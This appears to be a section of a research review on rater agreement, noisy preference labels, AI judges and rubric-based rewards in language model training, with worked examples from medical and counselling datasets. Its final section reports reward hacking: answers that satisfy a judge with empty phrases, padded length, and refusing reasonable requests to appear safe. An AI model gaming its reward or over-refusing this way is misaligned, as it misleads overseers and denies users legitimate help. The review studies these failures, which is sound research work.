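Studies often report agreement after training, but rarely compare trained raters with untrained ones. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement was still not high (kappas of 0.45 to 0.64), and the study doesn't show how much of it came from the calibration.

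Rewriting the instructions after a pilot looks more promising. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), annotators marked harmful events in hospital documents. After the researchers refined the guidelines, agreement rose from 0.532 to 0.701 for detailed categories and from 0.675 to 0.781 for broad ones. The pilot and the later test used different documents, and the annotators had practised in between, so clearer guidelines may not explain the whole improvement.

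Worked examples had a smaller effect on an AI judge. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the judge five marked answers before it graded students' chemistry exams, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. It corrected 54 marks but got 32 wrong that had been right without the examples. Human raters may learn more from examples, but they could also copy habits unrelated to the criterion.

### Gaining agreement by leaving things out

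The easiest way to raise agreement is to remove the rubric items that raters disagree about. Suppose the quality of a medical answer has two equally important and unrelated parts, coverage and clinical judgment, each with a variance of 1 across answers. Raters score coverage with an error variance of 0.25 and clinical judgment with an error variance of 4. A rubric that covers both parts has a single-rater reliability of 2 / (2 + 4.25) = 0.32. Dropping clinical judgment raises reliability to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

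The effect on validity depends on how many raters' scores the developer averages. The table shows the correlation between that average and the answer's true quality.

| Raters averaged | Both parts | Coverage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Dropping clinical judgment from the rubric improves the result with one rater, because the scores for it are mostly noise, but makes the result worse with three or more. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so its situation is closer to the bottom row. Random errors in the clinical judgment scores would largely cancel out over that many labels, but more labels can't make up for a rubric that omits clinical judgment. If experts instead hold firmly different views of good clinical judgment, averaging their scores produces a compromise between those views.

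The lawyers' results resemble the right-hand column, since pooling many rubric scores barely improved the ranking. Hospital records showed a similar trade-off, with higher agreement on criteria but smaller differences between hospitals.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how to check what a rubric rewards. Three students of Korean scored 24 AI essays and six school students' essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the three raters' average scores was 0.821 for the total score, but only 0.231 to 0.405 for natural phrasing and two creativity criteria.

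Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 points of the AI essays' lead. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. On the three criteria with low agreement, the school students' essays scored higher than the AI essays on average. Dropping those criteria to improve reliability would therefore widen the AI essays' lead to 23.34 points, on a scale with fewer points available. The readers also guessed who had written each essay while scoring it, so some of the differences may reflect what they expected from a student or an AI.

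The same breakdown works for medical answers. For each criterion, a developer can record how well raters agree, how often answers get full marks, and how much the criterion adds to the gap between two models' scores. If removing the low-agreement criteria changes the ranking of the models, low agreement alone can't justify removing them.

A second check is to have different experts compare the same answers in pairs without seeing the rubric, then look for pairs where most of them prefer the answer with the lower rubric score. Their reasons may reveal a missing criterion or a preference for longer answers. Some pairs should be equal in length to control for that preference.

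The developer can also make damaged copies of good answers. One copy might omit a warning about a drug interaction, and another might keep every required fact but recommend the wrong priority. Each copy should match the original in length and tone. One group of experts scores all the answers with the rubric, and another compares each original with its damaged copy. If the second group prefers the originals but the rubric scores hardly differ, the rubric is missing something that experts can recognize. If neither group notices the damage, the raters probably need better reference material before a better rubric.

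## Models trained on noisy, conflicting and criterion-based labels

Low agreement between raters matters for training only if it makes the trained model worse. The simplest test is to take labels treated as correct, reverse some of them, and train a model on the result.

### Reversing labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested the effect of wrong preference labels on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying to users. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then reversed a chosen share of the labels. Finally, they trained a smaller language model on the labels with DPO and used the gold model to compare its answers before and after training.

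When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it made the model worse when the labels were random. This fits the earlier formula for random flips, under which a developer needs about 6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.3 as it would with no flips, and 100 times as many at 0.45.

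Gao and colleagues also tested errors mostly on close pairs and errors caused by imprecise scores. At the same overall error rate, all three kinds did similar harm. This seems to contradict the argument that mistakes on close pairs matter less, but the use of win rate as the measure may explain it. Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a clear one, so it can't show whether a model has avoided the worst answers.

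The share of wrong labels in real datasets is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues put it at 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had both made random errors at that rate, they would have agreed 52% of the time, but they agreed about 63%. The 39% estimate is plausible only if the researchers were almost always right, so it probably includes some differences of opinion that aren't errors.

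Reward models show a similar gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones, trained reward models on the result and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Accuracy fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random. A random label is correct about half the time, so making half the labels random is roughly like reversing a quarter of them.

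Accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% unless every label was random, while accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. The researchers suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. If so, a reward model can learn from quite noisy labels to reject an obviously dangerous answer. The replies about suicide that most divided the three psychiatrists are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

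### Filtering and corrected losses

Discarding doubtful pairs helps with some errors. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose gold scores were far enough apart for the Bradley–Terry model to predict that at least 80% of raters would choose the same answer. This removed more than half of the data but improved results when errors were concentrated on pairs with similar scores or came from imprecise scores. It did not help with random label flips, which are equally common among clear pairs. Stricter filtering eventually left too little data. Gao and colleagues measured the score gaps with the gold model, but a developer would have to estimate them from the noisy labels.

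Another approach keeps all the labels and corrects the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for labels with a flip rate of e:

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed ] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier paracetamol example, the loss was 0.31 if the physician chose A and 1.31 if the physician chose B. With a flip rate e of 0.16, the corrected losses are 0.08 and 1.55. If A is the true preference, 84% of labels get the first value and 16% get the second, so the average is 0.31, the same as with clean labels. The formula divides by zero at a flip rate of 0.5, because labels flipped that often contain no information.

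Luo and colleagues tested this correction on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, reversing a larger share of its labels in each test. The table shows how often each model beat one trained on the original labels, so 50% means the two performed equally well.

| | Original labels | Least noise | More noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
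| Share of the damage repaired | – | 85% | 59% | 35% |

The correction repaired most of the damage at the lowest noise level but only about a third at the highest, even though the researchers supplied the true flip rate, which a developer has to guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation, a range well below the estimates above.

Treating every label as probably right, instead of certainly right, seems to help little. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), as the share of flipped labels rose to 40%, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.3% with this method and from 63.6% to 55.2% with ordinary DPO.

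Other methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* simulated flipped labels that were more common on some pairs than others. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly, corrected losses did moderately well, and a method that learned which pairs were prone to flips did best. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that its method beat the alternatives at every flip rate from 5% to 30%. But in Luo and colleagues' tests on noisy datasets, PLC-DPO did no better than their own method, with an average win rate of 39.2% compared with 39.3%. These results don't yet show which method is best.

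All of these experiments define one label as correct and any other as an error. A corrected loss can do harm when experts hold firm and conflicting views. For the earlier group of psychiatrists that split 60/40, the flip formula gives a misleading flip rate of 0.40. The correction then estimates the share of "clean" labels favouring the majority's answer as (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.80), or 100%, which would count every minority label as an error.

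### Counselling models and their judges

Two projects trained counseling models with the help of mental health professionals, but in both, an AI model supplied the training labels and judged the main result.

| | PsychoCounsel | Personalized psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training labels | GPT-4o | GPT-5, playing 100 patients |
| Judge of the main result | GPT-4o | GPT-5, playing 50 other patients |
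| Professionals who checked | 2 psychotherapists | 6 clinicians |
| Their agreement | 87% between the two | 65.5% on overall preference and 80.0% on safety, each clinician against the majority of the others |

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with professors of social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good reply to a client, including empathy, clarity, safety and support for the client's autonomy. Four AI models replied to each of about 26,000 client messages, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. The researchers averaged the scores and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, has 34,329 training pairs.

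Two therapists compared 200 of these pairs and agreed with each other on 174. On average, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5% of the time. That is high, but the one-point rule had already removed the close pairs, where experts are most likely to disagree. The data therefore contain little guidance on choosing between two good replies.

Reward models trained on the dataset predicted about 98% of the labels in a test set, compared with between 58% and 87% for general-purpose reward models. The 98% measures how well the models learned GPT-4o's judgments. A reward model that copied those judgments perfectly would still have disagreed with a therapist on more than one pair in ten.

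The researchers then used a reward model to train a small version of Llama 3. In each round, the language model wrote eight replies to a message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on that pair. GPT-4o preferred the final model's replies to its own in 87% of cases, or 77% when the replies had to be similar in length. The same two therapists also compared replies from the two models and agreed with GPT-4o's choice 82.5% of the time. They preferred the trained model on nearly every principle, so the evidence of improvement did not come only from the AI judge.

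Still, the principles may leave out something important. In one published example, a client fears that relatives want to kill them and refuses food in case it is poisoned. The preferred reply validates the client's distress and asks about other symptoms, but neither it nor GPT-4o's reply recommends an assessment for psychosis. Both replies would probably score worse for this omission on Reese and colleagues' yes/no questions about psychosis, though Zhang, Eack and Chen intended them as drafts for a therapist to review.

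In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with recent experience of a mental health disorder and turned 150 of the responses into patient profiles for GPT-5 to play. For each of 2,379 Reddit posts, 50 of these simulated patients ranked five replies on empathy, safety and other criteria. The researchers pooled the rankings and trained on the best and worst reply for each criterion, so the model learned the simulated patients' average preferences rather than any individual's.

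Six licensed clinicians then compared the trained and original models' replies to 100 posts, without knowing which was which. The published figures imply that most clinicians preferred the trained model on 64 posts and the original on 27, with 9 ties. That is a clear improvement, but GPT-5 had favoured the trained model on nearly all of the same posts. An AI judge with the same preferences as the source of the labels can greatly overstate the benefit of training.

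The clinicians' agreement with each other was low. The 65.5% figure excludes ties, and if the majority favoured the trained model 70% of the time, someone who picked it at random 70% of the time would still match the majority 58% of the time. With ties included, Fleiss' kappa was 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues say GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. On overall preference, GPT-5 matched the majority 70.3% of the time by choosing the trained model in every case that wasn't a tie.

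Both projects show that training towards an AI judge can produce replies that professionals tend to like, but neither tested using clinicians' own conflicting preferences as training labels.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Suppose every rater gives one answer a 3 out of 5, while half give another answer a 1 and half give it a 5. Both average 3, so an ordinary reward model fitted to these ratings would score them the same. A distributional reward model predicts how ratings will be spread. One version identifies answers likely to divide people by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s, which gives 0 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second.

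Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could recognize disputed pairs in their study of diverging preferences. The version just described picked out the disputed pair 65% of the time when given one from HelpSteer2 and one on which annotators agreed. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model did so 48% of the time, about as often as guessing. The distributional model was slightly worse at predicting which answer people preferred (65.9% against 68.3%). Another version, which predicts an average and a variance for each answer, matched the ordinary model at predicting preferences and picked out the disputed pair 58% of the time.

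With a success rate of 65%, the model is too unreliable for a safety check but could help a developer decide which answers to send to more experts. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive in another benchmark, and found that 21 led some AI models to comply and others to refuse, while 8 were ambiguous. They did not train a chatbot with distributional rewards, so the effect of these rewards on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

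In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained language models on conflicting ratings. In the study, 1,095 members of the public in the US and Germany rated answers to questions about gender for toxicity and other qualities. The researchers combined the ratings in different ways, trained seven models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

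| Ratings used for training | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating per answer, from a single rater | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or by how much. The main benefit therefore seems to come from using the information in all the ratings, not specifically from preserving minority views. Requiring unanimity did badly, at least partly because raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, which left little data.

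The same study found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than yes/no labels (0.242 against 0.198). The researchers created the yes/no labels from five-point ratings by merging points and dropping neutral ratings, so the result shows that discarding degrees of toxicity makes the reduction smaller. It is weak evidence about rubrics with many separate yes/no criteria, because their total can express degrees.

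Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the demographic groups that the researchers compared, far below the usual cut-off of 0.67, yet the ratings improved the models. This is direct evidence against rejecting a dataset on its alpha alone. However, these raters were not experts, and most people would want less toxicity, whereas some questions that divide clinicians have no answer that most people would prefer.

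### Whether experts can state their standards

Keeping every rating still produces one model for everyone. When experts follow different schools of care, a developer could attach each expert's declared approach to their labels and train a model to follow whichever approach the user or clinic selects. Rater A's and Rater C's views on disclaimers would become two settings instead of a compromise. Ali and colleagues' results offer limited support for this. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, so differences between groups of raters can carry over into a model's behaviour.

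However, an expert's stated approach is only useful if it predicts what they will prefer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine technology experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities. The researchers trained a model to reproduce each expert's scores, sometimes also giving it the expert's professional background, stated criteria and explanations of example scores.

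Fine-tuning on an expert's scores raised the share of exact matches from 16% to 33% on average. The researchers tested the written descriptions with model editing instead, which makes small targeted changes to what a model has stored. With only the expert's background added, exact matches averaged 29%. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and the average across all nine fell by about 3 points. Adding their explanations as well left the average about 5 points below the background-only result.

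Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. This fits the earlier finding that rheumatologists' stated weights predicted their judgments poorly. There are other explanations, though. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, and the editing technique was developed mainly for changing facts, so it may handle long descriptions badly. The researchers did not test whether the criteria would help in an ordinary prompt or in fine-tuning.

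Accuracy also varied by criterion, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right about 10% of the time, so the model must have favoured scores that the experts rarely gave for innovativeness. Exact matching counts such a difference in severity as a failure, even though a model could miss every score and still rank the proposals as the experts did.

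About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and these percentages are possible with as few as eight. Small changes in both directions look more like occasion noise than a change of standards, but this is uncertain because the sample size is unknown. The changes are still a reason for developers to collect repeat judgments before training a model to imitate one expert.

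### Turning rubric scores into a reward

A rubric avoids some of these difficulties by stating the target in advance. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on the criteria. This is like the earlier model of a global judgment, except that the rubric sets the weights.

For example, a physician writes three yes/no criteria for the earlier question about paracetamol from a user whose cold remedy also contains it. "States the maximum daily dose" has a weight of 0.4, "warns that the cold remedy also contains paracetamol" has 0.5, and "mentions alcohol" has 0.1. The language model writes four answers, and an AI judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

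| Answer | Dose | Cold remedy | Alcohol | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.275 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.525 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.375 |

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the group, here 0.625, and adjusts for how spread out the rewards are. It then makes answers like B and D more likely and answers like A and C less likely. If all four answers met every criterion, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from this prompt. A rubric therefore has to become more demanding as the model improves.

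Developers can also turn the scores into preference labels, for example by pairing D with C, and train with DPO. Shan and Shao describe both routes. Rubrics as Rewards, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses GRPO with a rubric for each prompt. The judge either marks each criterion separately, with the marks combined in a weighted sum, or gives one score based on the whole rubric. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, by Viswanathan and colleagues, uses a separate checklist for each instruction and trains with DPO. It also uses general criteria and programs that verify some requirements.

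In their survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues conclude from Viswanathan's work and another paper that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. Shan and Shao are more cautious, pointing out that results are hard to compare because studies use different starting models, tests and training methods. A rubric also often gives the judge facts that an ordinary reward model doesn't have, such as the contents of the cold remedy. A comparison would have to give both systems the same facts to isolate the benefit of the rubric's structure.

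Beikzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of criteria. With the same training method, a model trained on criteria from therapy won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, and one trained on general principles of conversation won 56.9%. Part of that gap may exist because the evaluation favored the therapy criteria. GPT-5 was the judge, and the patient profiles it used listed how much each patient valued empathy, active listening and the other therapy criteria.

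Their results also show that adding criteria can reduce the gain on an individual criterion. A model trained only on empathy won 93.6% of comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. A model trained on both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. A model trained on safety plus five therapy criteria won 52.3% of safety comparisons and the original model won 46.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ali and colleagues saw a similar effect. Training on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training on emotional awareness as well reduced it by only 0.159.

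Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that safety should be a hard constraint, but their training method treats it as one objective among several, so gains on the others can outweigh a loss in safety. Capping the reward whenever an answer fails a critical criterion, similar to the worst-item rule in the suicide-risk rubric VERA-MH, would come closer to a hard constraint.

### Meeting the criteria without being better

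Training rewards whatever the judge accepts as meeting the rubric. In the example, an answer could say "I have considered your other medicines" without mentioning that the cold remedy contains paracetamol, and a careless judge might give it the 0.5. Shan and Shao call this surface pattern matching. They say a model can also exploit the rubric by padding its answers to seem complete, or by doing well on one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing reasonable requests to appear safe.

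The PsychoCounsel model shows signs of padding its replies. They tended to be longer than GPT-4o's, and the therapists' comparisons changed when the researchers required similar lengths.

| Therapists preferred the trained model for | No length limit | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 86% | 77% |
| Relevance | 83% | 79% |
| Clarity | 20% | 66% |
| Safety | 77% | 81% |
| Encouraging self-exploration | 100% | 94% |
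| Supporting autonomy | 94% | 83% |
| Suiting the client's stage of change | 59% | 74% |

Clarity and conciseness was one of the seven principles behind the training labels, yet without a length limit the therapists found GPT-4o's replies clearer 80% of the time. Averaging the scores had let gains on other principles outweigh the loss of clarity. Limiting length largely fixed this, with a modest loss of empathy and autonomy. Some expert evidence therefore supports a length limit as an easy remedy, although each column of results is based on only 100 pairs of replies.

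Zhang, Eack and Chen also compared two sources of training pairs. When the language model trained on the fixed dataset, its win rates against GPT-4o rose and then fell during training, which the researchers associate with exploitation of the reward. Win rates were more stable when it trained on pairs of its own replies, ranked by the reward model. Fresh replies let the reward model penalize habits that the language model has developed. But GPT-4o was again the judge, so the comparison could fail to reveal faults that neither GPT-4o nor the reward model detects.

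Most other remedies are still proposals. Shan and Shao suggest scoring a fixed set of answers throughout training to check whether the judge's scoring changes. They define drift as 1 minus the correlation between the judge's current and original scores. This would detect a judge that changes during training but miss one that has always accepted empty phrases.

They also discuss systems that rewrite their own rubrics during training. One system started with the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and eventually revised it to include the correct answer, 144, and how to derive it. The medical equivalent would be replacing "warns about interactions" with "says that the cold remedy contains paracetamol". That closes the loophole for this prompt, but only if whoever revises the rubric knows what the remedy contains.

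Shan and Shao list divergence between rubric scores and human preferences as another possible warning sign. A developer could check for it by having experts who haven't seen the rubric compare answers of similar length from early and late in training. If the rubric scores keep rising while the experts no longer prefer the later answers, the model is probably learning to satisfy the rubric instead of the user.
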